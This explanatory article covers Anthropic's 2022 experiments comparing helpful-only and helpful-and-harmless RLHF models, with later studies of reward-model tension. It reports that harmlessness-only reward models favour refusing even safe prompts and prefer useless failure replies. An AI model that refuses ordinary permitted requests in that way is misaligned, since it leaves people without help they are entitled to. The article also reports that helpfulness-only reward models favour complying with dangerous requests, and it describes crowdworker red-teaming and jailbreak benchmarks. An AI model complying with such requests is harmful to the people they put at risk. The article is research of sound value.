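# Helpful-only and helpful-and-harmless models in Anthropic's 2022 experiments with human feedback

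## How the two kinds of model were trained

Engineers first train a large language model on hundreds of billions of words until it can predict the next word well. At that stage, it is about as likely to continue a question as to answer it. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred.

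In 2022 the AI company Anthropic ran this training in two versions. "Helpful-only" models learned only from people's judgements of which answer was more helpful. "HH" (helpful and harmless) models also learned from a separate set of judgements about which answer was more harmful.

The two versions were trained in mostly the same way, so comparing them gives evidence on whether a model rewarded only for helpfulness also becomes harmless. People who ask for help mostly prefer civil, well-meant answers, so rewarding helpfulness might also produce some harmlessness. But a model that gets better at following requests also gets better at following harmful ones.

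### The aim: helpful, honest and harmless

Askell, Bai and colleagues set out the goal behind both versions a few months earlier, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which calls an AI system "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. The paper briefly explains each word. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, without padding, and asks for details when it needs them. An honest one gives accurate information, with a confidence that matches how often it is right, and doesn't claim abilities it lacks. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive advice.

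According to the note on helpfulness, the assistant should attempt the task as long as doing so isn't harmful. On a strict reading, an assistant that refuses to explain bomb-making is no less helpful for it, and a perfectly helpful model would be harmless more or less by definition. Askell and colleagues still expected the criteria to conflict in practice, for example when a user wants help with a harmful activity. They also wrote that people and cultures disagree about what counts as harmful and how harmful it is. Much therefore depends on how the people who supplied the judgements understood "helpful" and "harmful".

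### The starting model

Bai, Jones and colleagues put the aim into practice in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), the main source for the comparison. They knew of no earlier work that had directly studied the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and used a model of the largest size for nearly all the conversations with human workers.

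That model was already somewhat assistant-like before it was trained on any human feedback. Askell and colleagues had written a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations between a person and a courteous AI. A plain language model tends to continue in the same manner when this prompt is placed before a user's question. Bai and colleagues made the effect permanent with a procedure called context distillation. They ran a plain model with the prompt over a body of text, half from the original training data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. At each position they stored the 50 most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) and their probabilities. They then trained the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt. The resulting context-distilled model behaves roughly as if the 14 conversations were always there.

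None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, but Askell and colleagues observed that prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because of the personality the dialogues suggested. This slightly complicates the later comparison, because if an April 2022 helpful-only model declines something harmful, the cause may well be the distilled prompt rather than training for helpfulness.

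### Two tasks for the crowdworkers

The human judgements came from workers on two online labour platforms, Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork. A worker typed a message, saw two possible replies, chose one, and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strong each preference was. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons at the weakest level and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

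In the helpfulness task, workers asked the model for advice, an answer, or a piece of work such as editing a document. At each turn they picked the more helpful and honest reply. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful", so even a "helpful-only" model was trained partly for honesty. This probably added only a little honesty to the objective, because nobody expected the workers to check facts, and the workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work.

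The other task was red-teaming, or deliberately trying to get a model to say or assist with something harmful. Workers might ask the model to help plan a bank robbery, or try to provoke it into toxic language. In this task they picked the *more harmful* of the two replies. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe the task at greater length in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and give practical reasons for the choice. Two replies per turn give an attacker twice as many chances to get a harmful reply, and each choice produces a pair with one reply labelled "more harmful". Because the conversation continued from the reply they picked, choosing the worse one also let workers pursue an attack to its end.

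For training, the researchers reversed the workers' choices. Suppose a worker asks how to get into a neighbour's house and gets two replies, one with advice on locks and one claiming not to understand the question. The worker picks the advice on locks, and the conversation continues from there, but the training data labels the other reply as better. The preference model, described below, therefore learns to give lower scores to more harmful replies.

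As a side effect of this design, helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, because each turn built on the better reply, while red-team conversations got worse. Bai and colleagues later advised other researchers against the design, which they linked to the stock refusals of some HH models.

### Nobody defined the words

Bai and colleagues let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" mostly "as they see fit". Ganguli and colleagues also left "harmful" undefined, because they considered the concept complex and subjective. The hope was that a varied crowd would supply judgements about as useful as those from a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

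It is unclear how varied the crowd was. Early in the project, about 20 workers produced some 80% of the data. The researchers decided whom to keep mainly by spot-checking how well people wrote, and did not screen anyone for agreement with a standard. When they later checked agreement on about 320 comparisons, they found that Anthropic's own researchers and the crowdworkers had chosen the same reply only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with similar projects, but they suspected that the sample was unusually bad because the preference models also did several percentage points worse on it than on the full test set.

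Disagreement of this size has a limited effect on the comparison between the two kinds of model. If it is mostly random noise, it makes the preference models less accurate, but there is no obvious reason it would make a helpful-only model look more harmful than it is. If it reflects a steady difference in taste, the models learned the workers' idea of helpfulness and harm, which may differ from the one Askell and colleagues wrote down.

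An outside audit suggests that the harmlessness data in particular fell well short of that written aim. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random tenth of the "less harmful" replies in the released dataset's 42,000 red-team comparisons, about 4,200 in all. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, by producing gibberish, repeating the question, or asking for more information. The remaining 43.7% were still harmful, but less so than the alternative.

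The workers' own prompts varied just as widely. Some involved violent crime, and in one a worker asked the model what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

The audit's categories are a bit severe. The auditors, who did the labelling themselves, counted replies that asked for more information as failures, though asking may sometimes be a sensible response to an unclear request. Anthropic's labels were also only relative judgements, and a preference model can learn something useful from a bad answer paired with a worse one. Still, "trained on harmlessness data" overstates the quality of the data, because many of the comparisons the HH models learned from were between a harmful reply and a useless one, or between two harmful ones.

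### How much data there was

Bai and colleagues gathered the comparisons in three batches, each with a different kind of model writing the replies.

| Batch | What wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The context-distilled model, with a preference model selecting the best of several attempts (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
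| Online | A succession of RLHF models, renewed about once a week for some five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The base and rejection-sampling batches make up the paper's "static" dataset, which has 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-team comparisons. Most of the April results are based on this dataset. The final "online" HH model used all three batches.

Almost all the harmlessness comparisons in the last column come from the earliest and weakest models, and the online batch added none. Workers kept judging the helpfulness of replies as the models improved, while the harmlessness data stayed roughly the same. The online HH model was therefore trained on much more up-to-date data for helpfulness than for harmlessness.

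### From choices to a score

The preference model generalizes from the workers' few tens of thousands of choices to conversations that no worker had. It takes in a conversation and one candidate reply, and outputs a single number, which is higher for replies that people would be more likely to choose.

Bai and colleagues built their preference models from language models. After the usual training on text, they trained each one on public preference data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then made one pass through the crowdworkers' comparisons. The preference model takes the whole conversation as input but scores only the final reply.

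The score has a definite meaning in terms of probability. For two replies A and B to the same conversation,

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A}}$$

where $P(A > B)$ is the predicted probability that a worker prefers A to B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the exponent is −1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. Only the difference counts, and a score on its own says nothing about whether a reply is good in any absolute sense.

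On the held-out data, the probabilities predicted by preference models trained on helpfulness alone matched workers' choices very closely. Preference models trained on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, so the reward signal for helpful-and-harmless models was a little less exact.

An HH preference model is a single network trained on a mix of helpfulness and red-team comparisons. It outputs one score, rather than adding up separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues suggested that such a network may in effect learn to identify the type of conversation first and then score the reply accordingly. A helpful-only preference model is trained only on helpfulness comparisons, so it has no chance to learn that distinction. It scores an answer about bomb-making using whatever it learned from conversations in which people wanted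 help.

### From the score to a finished model

The language model that writes the answers is called the policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy but not the preference model, which is a separate network. In outline, the prompts are the conversations from the comparisons, with the two replies removed. The policy writes one new reply to each prompt, and the preference model scores it, with no human judgment at this stage. A standard algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make high-scoring replies more likely, while limiting how far the policy can move in a single step.

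The static dataset supplied 137,000 prompts. The researchers generated another 369,000 by showing a large language model about ten good human-written queries at a time and having it write similar ones.

The quantity that training maximises is the preference model's score with a small deduction:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{policy}_0)$$

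Here $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the score from the preference model, and $\text{policy}_0$ is the policy before reinforcement learning. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the current policy's probabilities for its replies differ from those of $\text{policy}_0$. It is zero when the probabilities are the same and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

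Such a penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Here the penalty was very small. Bai and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ to 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the deduction was usually less than 0.1. By the formula above, a score difference of 0.1 moves a predicted preference from 50% to about 52.5%. The researchers thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary.

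The helpful-only models started from a context-distilled model that had some caution about harm. The penalty can't have done much to preserve that caution. Where the caution survived, it was presumably because dropping it would not have raised the helpfulness score much, or because training stopped before the policy had changed very much.

### What exactly differed

In the April experiments, the researchers trained the preference model for a helpful-only model only on helpfulness comparisons. For an HH model, they used both helpfulness and red-team comparisons. This difference affected the policy because the preference model supplied its reward.

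The two kinds of policy also differ in their prompts for reinforcement learning, which, as Bai and colleagues describe the procedure, come from the same comparisons that trained the preference model. An HH policy therefore practised on red-team conversations as well as ordinary ones. A helpful-only policy, on this description, practised on conversations from the helpfulness task and on machine-written additions, so its behaviour towards a would-be bank robber would mostly carry over from training on other things. If the two kinds of model differ in harmlessness, some of the gap could come from the prompts rather than from the preference model.

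"Helpful-only" here means that the researchers left out the data about harm. They did not teach these models that harmful requests deserve an answer, or penalise them for refusing one, as developers have done with some later models also called helpful-only. They also did not tell the workers on the helpfulness task to set their scruples aside. A worker who thought a nasty reply was unhelpful could mark it down, and that judgement would have gone into training the helpful-only model like any other.

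Anthropic trained a new pair later the same year for *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). That paper is mainly about another method, in which an AI system's own judgements, guided by a short list of written principles, replace the human labels for harm. The method needed a helpful-only model to start from, and the researchers wanted helpful-only and HH models to compare the results with. As before, they trained "helpful" models only on the helpfulness data and "HH" models on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data. They counted an answer as harmful if it harmed the user or helped the user towards harmful aims.

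The settings for reinforcement learning stayed the same, but two other parts of the design changed. The December policies started from plain pretrained models, which had been improved since April, and skipped context distillation. The researchers had seen little benefit from that step compared with the effect of reinforcement learning. The December policies therefore started without any caution that the 14 invented conversations had supplied in April.

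Bai and colleagues also changed the prompts in the December paper, giving every reinforcement-learning run the same set to make the comparison a controlled one. The set contained about 674,000 red-team prompts, most of them machine-written, and about 610,000 helpfulness prompts. The December helpful-only policy was therefore trained on harmful requests too, and a preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored its answers.

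The December pair is therefore a cleaner test of the reward, since the prompts can't explain a difference between the two models. It is also a harder test of the helpful-only model. In April, a helpful-only policy could keep some of its original behavior towards harmful requests because training rarely included them. The December training included them constantly, so the model's behavior depended on which answers to them a helpfulness-only preference model scores highest.

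## Preference models tested on the objective they were not trained for

Researchers can find out what a reward would encourage before they train a policy on it. They take pairs of replies that people have already judged and count how often the preference model scores the reply people chose higher than the other. Random guessing would be right half the time.

In the April 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues took preference models trained only on helpfulness and tested them on pairs from the red-team conversations, where the correct choice was the less harmful reply. They also tested models trained only on harmlessness on pairs from the helpfulness task.

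### The mixing experiment

The two extremes were part of a larger experiment in which Bai and colleagues built eleven training sets, running from all helpfulness comparisons to all red-team comparisons in steps of 10%. Each set had 42,000 comparisons, about as many as the red-team data could supply, so no model had the advantage of more data. They trained preference models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on these sets and tested them on held-out comparisons of both kinds.

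Preference models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did much worse than guessing on the other objective. The helpfulness-only models tended to score the more harmful reply higher, and the harmlessness-only models tended to score the less helpful reply higher. Bai and colleagues plotted the accuracies and described these results as "far below random chance levels".

Even on their own objective, preference models are far from perfect. For models trained and tested on helpfulness, Bai and colleagues fitted a rough formula:

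$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{8 \times 10^{4}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of comparisons in training. With 52 billion parameters and 42,000 comparisons, the formula gives an accuracy of about 71%. A model that reversed every choice would still be right 29% of the time, where the original was wrong. If the red-team pairs have a similar ceiling, "far below chance" probably means between 30% and 50%.

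### Why below chance is worse than chance

An accuracy of 50% on red-team pairs would mean that the helpfulness score was unrelated to harm. Training a policy on that score might still make it more or less harmful, but the score would not consistently favor either outcome. An accuracy well below 50% means that the more harmful response usually gets the higher score, so the score still contains information about harm. If a helpfulness-only model were right on 35% of pairs, reversing its rankings would make it right on 65%.

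Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi. One reply explains how, and the other declines and gives a reason. A helpfulness-only preference model scores the explanation 2 points higher. By the formula that links scores to preferences, it predicts that a worker would choose the explanation with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.135} \approx 88\%$$

The harmlessness label marks the explanation as the worse reply, so the test counts this prediction as a fairly confident error. The prediction may still be quite accurate about helpfulness. If 100 workers had to pick the more helpful reply, 88 might well pick the explanation. Using the score as the whole reward causes a problem, because a policy that sometimes wrote one reply and sometimes the other would earn 2 more points for the explanation. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was far too small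 to offset that.

### What the red-team pairs measure

The test pairs all came from conversations in which a worker was trying to get something harmful out of the model. Ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a cover letter, rarely require a choice between a helpful reply and a harmless one. The experiment therefore does not measure how often a helpfulness-only reward would favour harm in ordinary use.

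The pairs are also unusual because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply. By the third or fourth turn, the assistant had often already gone along with the request. A preference model takes the whole conversation as input, so it may give a sudden refusal a low score partly because the refusal is inconsistent with the assistant's earlier replies.

Chehbouni and colleagues found that few of the "less harmful" replies were proper refusals, and many were failures such as gibberish. A model trained only for helpfulness should score a coherent reply above gibberish on any subject, but the test counts this as an error when the coherent reply was the more harmful one. The wifi example, which pairs clear instructions with a clear refusal, is more clear-cut than most of the real pairs.

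This could also explain some of the reverse result. A model trained only on harmlessness comparisons learns from many pairs in which the winning reply is a failure. Chehbouni and colleagues warned that models might learn to aim for such failures. A preference model that learned this would do badly at picking the more helpful of two ordinary answers.

### The same test with proper refusals

Later work compared more closely matched models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 preference models, which they call reward models, on the public version of Anthropic's data. They started from six small language models: three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and three sizes of the newer SmolLM2 (135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters). They trained each one separately on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons,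 and both, using three random seeds for each combination.

They then tested the models on public benchmarks for preference models. The table gives average accuracies on five of these benchmarks. Each consists of pairs, so guessing would score 50%. XSTest combines unsafe prompts with safe prompts that contain alarming words.

| Test | Correct choice | Helpfulness-only | Harmlessness-only | Mixed |
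|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Refusal | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, safe prompts | Answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | Better answer | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |

The helpfulness-only models almost never scored the refusal higher when the request was dangerous. So the below-chance result does not depend on gibberish in the red-team data, and accuracy falls much further below chance with proper refusals.

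In the two XSTest rows, the helpfulness-only models scored the answer above the refusal for 91% of the safe prompts and about 88% of the unsafe ones. They had learned to favour answering in general, rather than harm as such. The harmlessness-only models were just as indiscriminate in favouring refusal, which they scored higher for 99% of the unsafe prompts and 94% of the safe ones.

In the 2022 experiments, the preference model trained only for helpfulness scored below chance at identifying the less harmful reply to red-team prompts, because that reply is usually the one that does less of what the user asked. A policy trained on this model's scores would help whoever asks, including would-be burglars, but the result doesn't suggest that it would bring up burglary with someone who wanted a recipe.

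The AlpacaEval row supports the worry about the harmlessness data. Its easy pairs compare answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. The preference models trained only on harmlessness data scored Alpaca's answer higher about 82% of the time, even though the instructions are ordinary and pose little danger.

The AlpacaEval result casts some doubt on Tanwar and Atanasova's suggestion that harmlessness training makes a preference model more robust to misleading answers. Four of their tests pair a reply that follows the instruction with one that only looks good. The harmlessness-only models scored between 64% and 74% on these, and the helpfulness-only models between 21% and 41%. But a model that tends to give low scores to polished answers would also do well on these tests, because the polished answer is the wrong one, and the AlpacaEval result suggests that the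 harmlessness-only models had this tendency.

### Training on both kinds of data

Preference models trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data did much better than those trained on only one. Bai and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on the two objectives and plotted it against the share of helpfulness data. For large models, the curve rose steeply from both ends and was nearly flat in between, so adding a little of the missing data recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the exact proportions mattered little after that. For small models, accuracy peaked clearly in the middle and fell gradually on both sides.

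They found the same pattern when they kept all the data and changed how much each kind counted. Training a preference model means reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores predict people's choices. Bai and colleagues multiplied the harmlessness part of the loss by a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

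Anthropic's researchers tried weighting the red-team comparisons by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Average accuracy was higher at 2 or 3 than at 1, as one would roughly expect, since the static dataset had about 2.2 helpfulness comparisons for every red-team comparison and a weight of 2 or 3 roughly balances the two. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percentage points in the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5 points in the 52-billion-parameter model.

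The largest mixed models also did well on material outside the workers' conversations. The preference model chose the intended reply 86% of the time on comparisons that Askell and colleagues had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another research group had reported that humans averaged 75% on the same comparisons. The mixed models also gave lower scores to replies labelled harmful in a public collection of hostile conversations with chatbots.

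Bai and colleagues suspected that a mixed preference model identifies the type of conversation before it scores the reply. If so, size may help because larger models would be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, and the proportions in the training data would therefore affect them less.

Bai and colleagues also measured how far a model's internal activity on a prompt lay from its typical activity on helpfulness prompts. Given one helpfulness prompt and one red-team prompt, the measure placed the red-team prompt further away about 85% of the time in the largest model, even though it used no red-team examples. It was less accurate in smaller models. This is decent evidence that a large network already represents the two kinds of prompt differently, and a preference model built from it could use that difference.

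The XSTest results also fit the conjecture. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models scored the answer higher for 64% of the safe prompts but only 14% of the unsafe ones. Neither kind of single-objective model distinguished safe from unsafe prompts nearly as well. The average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts is about 51% for the helpfulness-only models, 52% for the harmlessness-only models and 75% for the mixed ones.

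A preference model could tell from vocabulary which part of the dataset many prompts came from, without learning much about what makes a request harmful. When Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the conversations by topic, the helpfulness part covered topics such as cooking, history and holidays, while the red-team part covered piracy, relationships and alcohol. The only topic the two parts shared was talk between workers and the model about the conversation itself. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appeared more often in the red-team part, so a model that relied on vocabulary might apply the harmlessness standard to an innocent question about Ramadan.

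### When the prompt doesn't reveal the standard

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found the same sorting in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They trained preference models on the public Anthropic data, starting from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2. A model trained on both parts of the data with the original labels could identify the type of prompt, and it scored replies to harmful prompts by harmfulness and replies to other prompts by helpfulness.

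The prompts revealed which standard each label followed, which was a nuisance in a study of conflicts between standards. To remove this clue, the researchers picked half of the comparisons at random and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel them by the other standard. Some red-team pairs now had helpfulness labels and some ordinary pairs had harmlessness labels, so the prompt no longer indicated the standard.

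A preference model in that position can only average over the two standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what kind of average it learns, assuming unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all possible replies. It ranks replies by their Borda count, a quantity from the theory of voting:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible replies, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is their number, and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a judge prefers $a$ to $b$, taken over both kinds of judgement. The Borda count of a reply is therefore its average chance of beating another reply.

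One of Anthropic's test prompts asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proper article beats 90% of other replies on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness, while a refusal beats 10% on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness. If half the labels follow each standard, the article wins 55% of its comparisons and the refusal wins 50%, so the article gets the higher score. These win rates don't measure how bad a reply is, so the article would still score higher if cutting down the sign were likely to kill someone, provided the percentages stayed the same.

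With the relabelled data, the model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels did worse on each objective than the model trained for that objective alone. It scored the more helpful reply higher in 68.2% of the human-labelled helpfulness pairs, against 72.6% for the helpfulness-only model. Siththaranjan and colleagues also used 187 pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot out of refusing. The model trained on both scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of these pairs, against 3.7% for the harmlessness-only model.

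Two other results complicate the below-chance finding. The harmlessness-only model got 49.5% of the helpfulness pairs right, about the same as guessing. The helpfulness-only model scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of the jailbreak pairs, but with only 187 pairs, that is also indistinguishable from guessing.

The relabelling probably explains the first of these. The harmlessness labels now also covered ordinary requests, and the instructions given to GPT-3.5 listed "inappropriate and unhelpful" replies among the harmful ones, so the two standards would often agree on everyday questions. The 2022 harmlessness models never saw such questions, because all their training pairs came from attacks. The strong opposition that Bai and colleagues measured therefore depends partly on how they divided the conversations between the two tasks.

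The 52.4% is harder to explain, given how strongly Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness-only models favoured compliance. In the 2023 experiment, the helpfulness labels covered red-team prompts too, and GPT-3.5, which supplied many of the labels, may have rated a clear refusal as the more helpful reply more often than a crowdworker would. The safe replies in the jailbreak pairs, which came from ChatGPT and Claude, may also have been better written than the refusals in the other benchmarks. A helpfulness-only preference model won't necessarily score harmful compliance higher, because much depends on who judges helpfulness and on which requests.

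### What mixing costs

If large preference models can sort requests, mixing the two objectives in training should reduce their accuracy only slightly. Mixing did make the 2022 models slightly under-confident, and Tanwar and Atanasova saw something similar. Even on pairs that a mixed model ranked correctly, its scores were closer to zero than those of the single-objective models. In reinforcement learning, this reduces the difference in reward between a good reply and a bad one.

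Bai and colleagues also checked whether any second task would interfere in the same way. They took a 2020 dataset from OpenAI researchers of people's preferences between summaries and rewrote it as conversations in which a user asks for a summary of an article. They trained preference models on the summaries, on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, and on everything together. Large models trained on everything did as well on each part as models trained on that part alone.

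This rules out the simplest explanation of the tension, that a preference model has too little capacity for two skills. Bai and colleagues concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was relatively unusual. The comparison slightly favours summarisation, though, because the summarisation prompts all began with the same request, so a model could recognise them at once. Judging summaries also never requires a model to score a reply lower for doing what the user asked. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

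Tanwar and Atanasova were more pessimistic about mixing, partly because of a measure they call behavioural retention. This is the share of test items the mixed model got right, out of those that at least one of the two single-objective models got right. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. They read this as a sign that joint training loses much of what separate training achieves.

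The measure is too harsh to support that conclusion. When one model nearly always favours answering and the other nearly always favours refusing, one of them is right on almost every item, so retention is little more than the mixed model's own accuracy. On offensive requests, for instance, retention was 87.2% and accuracy was 87.0%, and on dangerous requests they were 42.6% and 41.6%. An assistant built from the two single-objective models would need some way of knowing which to trust on each request, and the mixed model has to learn that same skill.

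The mixed models came closer to the single-objective models on helpfulness than on harmlessness. Averaged over all 17 helpfulness tests, they scored about 50%, only one point below the helpfulness-only models. (Some of these tests offer more than two replies, so guessing would score less than 50% on them.) On the eight harmlessness tests, they scored about 61%, ten points below the harmlessness-only models. Most of those eight tests reward refusing, so a model that refuses everything scores well on them. But 41.6% on dangerous requests is still a failure, because the typical mixed model scored the compliant reply higher more often than not.

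### Inside the mixed models

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict between the two objectives inside the networks. For each objective, they found the 10% of neurons (individual units) that were most active on that objective's data and set their output to zero. In the harmlessness-only models, this lowered harmlessness scores by about 12 points and slightly raised helpfulness scores. In the helpfulness-only models, it lowered helpfulness scores by about 7 points and raised harmlessness scores by about 5. They concluded that these neurons improve performance on one objective and reduce it on the other.

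Added randomness could explain much of this. Switching off the harmlessness-only model's most active neurons lowered its score from 98.7% to 71.2% on XSTest's unsafe prompts and raised it from 5.8% to 32.8% on the safe ones. Both scores moved towards 50%, as they would if the damage had made the model's choices more random. More randomness would raise the score of a model that is nearly always wrong. Most of the other scores also moved towards chance.

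In the work on the mixed models, about half of the neurons selected for one objective were also selected for the other, compared with 30% in random selections matched layer by layer. These shared neurons made up less than 5% of the total. Switching them off in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to either objective lowered scores by about one point at most.

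Shared neurons might hold something useful to both objectives, such as whether a reply makes sense. To check, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these neurons from each single-objective model into the mixed model, one at a time, and recorded whether the two copies changed its accuracy in the same direction. They scored agreement as +1 and opposition as −1. On the harmlessness tests, the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On the helpfulness tests, the average was −0.04, which is too close to zero to mean much, compared with +0.09 for randomly chosen neurons.

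The two objectives seem to have opposite effects on the same neurons, at least when the choice is between answering and refusing. This helps locate the conflict but doesn't show that a network has to resolve it badly, and all the networks in the study were small.

### Whether size removes the conflict

The largest model Tanwar and Atanasova trained is about a thirtieth the size of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues had reported that small preference models handle the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data poorly, so problems at this scale are expected. It is more useful to ask whether the problems shrink as the models grow.

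In the SmolLM2 family, the gap between the mixed model and the single-objective models narrowed as size increased. On held-out Anthropic data, the mixed model fell short of the average of the two single-objective models, each tested on its own part of the data, by about 6 percentage points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. Accuracy on dangerous requests rose from 15% to 36% to 69% over the same three sizes. The GPT-2 family shows no such trend, with a shortfall of about 5 points for the small model, 3.5 for the medium and 6 for the large. The large model's three runs varied far more than those of any other model, so one of them may have gone wrong, but even without the large model's figure, GPT-2 would offer only weak support for the trend.

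One possible reason is that size is only a rough proxy for how well a model understands requests. SmolLM2 is a much newer family than GPT-2, and its models may understand requests better, and so sort them better, at the same number of parameters. The mix of data may also have mattered. About 73% of the public dataset is helpfulness comparisons, and the mixed models learned from it without any reweighting. Bai and colleagues got better average accuracy by giving the harmlessness comparisons two or three times the weight, and found that small models were the most sensitive to that choice. A heavier weight might have improved the results on dangerous requests but made those on helpfulness somewhat worse.

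The 2026 results are therefore compatible with the claim that mixing works in large preference models, and the SmolLM2 trend somewhat supports it, but the results can't confirm it at 52 billion parameters. They also show that a model can have a serious weakness even when its overall accuracy drops only slightly. The 1.7-billion-parameter mixed model was only a point behind on Anthropic's data, yet it scored the compliant reply higher for 31% of the dangerous requests.

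## Side-by-side human judgements of the trained models

Anthropic compared the finished policies by having crowdworkers talk to them and choose between their answers. Tests on a preference model show which replies score highly, but not what a policy trained on those scores will write. Training may stop before the policy reaches the highest-scoring replies, or the policy may learn to write high-scoring replies of a kind that no worker ever judged.

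### From choices to Elo scores

In these tests a worker held one conversation with two models at once. At each turn both models wrote a reply, the worker chose one, and the conversation continued. Each chosen reply counted as a win for the model that wrote it. Workers compared the models on helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so each model has two win records.

Bai and colleagues converted these records into Elo scores, the rating system from chess. The predicted probability that a worker prefers model A to model B is

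$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the two ratings. The rival's rating comes first in the exponent, so raising A's rating raises its win rate. (The April paper prints only a "Δ" there, and with the subtraction the other way round the better model would appear to lose most of its comparisons.) If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.562), or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%.

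This is the same formula that links preference-model scores to choices, but in different units, so one point of preference-model score equals about 174 Elo points. In the earlier example, the wifi instructions scored 2 points above a refusal, which is equivalent to a lead of about 350 Elo points.

With only two models, the ratings just restate the win rate: 640 wins against 360 is a lead of 100 points. With many models in different pairings, the researchers looked for the set of ratings that made the whole record of wins most probable. A pair in which A won $N_A$ times and B won $N_B$ times contributes

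$$\log P = N_A \log p + N_B \log(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the probability, from the Elo formula above, that A wins a single comparison. The best ratings are the ones that make the sum over all pairs as large as possible.

Rating every model on a single scale can distort the larger gaps. If A leads B by 2 preference-model points and B leads C by 2, workers prefer the better model 88% of the time in each pairing. The ratings then imply that A leads C by 4 points and that workers would prefer A 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues expected the real lead in such a case to be smaller, so the gap between two neighbouring models is more trustworthy than the gap between two models far apart.

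The researchers also excluded comparisons in which the worker was unsure which reply was better. If workers preferred one model on only 32% of turns, preferred the other on 18%, and were unsure on the remaining half, the Elo scores would still show a 100-point lead, because the judgements that counted would split 64 to 36.

Another problem is that the two models share a conversation. If the helpful-only model explains how to pick a lock and the worker continues from that reply, the HH model has to answer the next question as though it had given the explanation itself. This probably makes the two models look more alike than they would in separate conversations.

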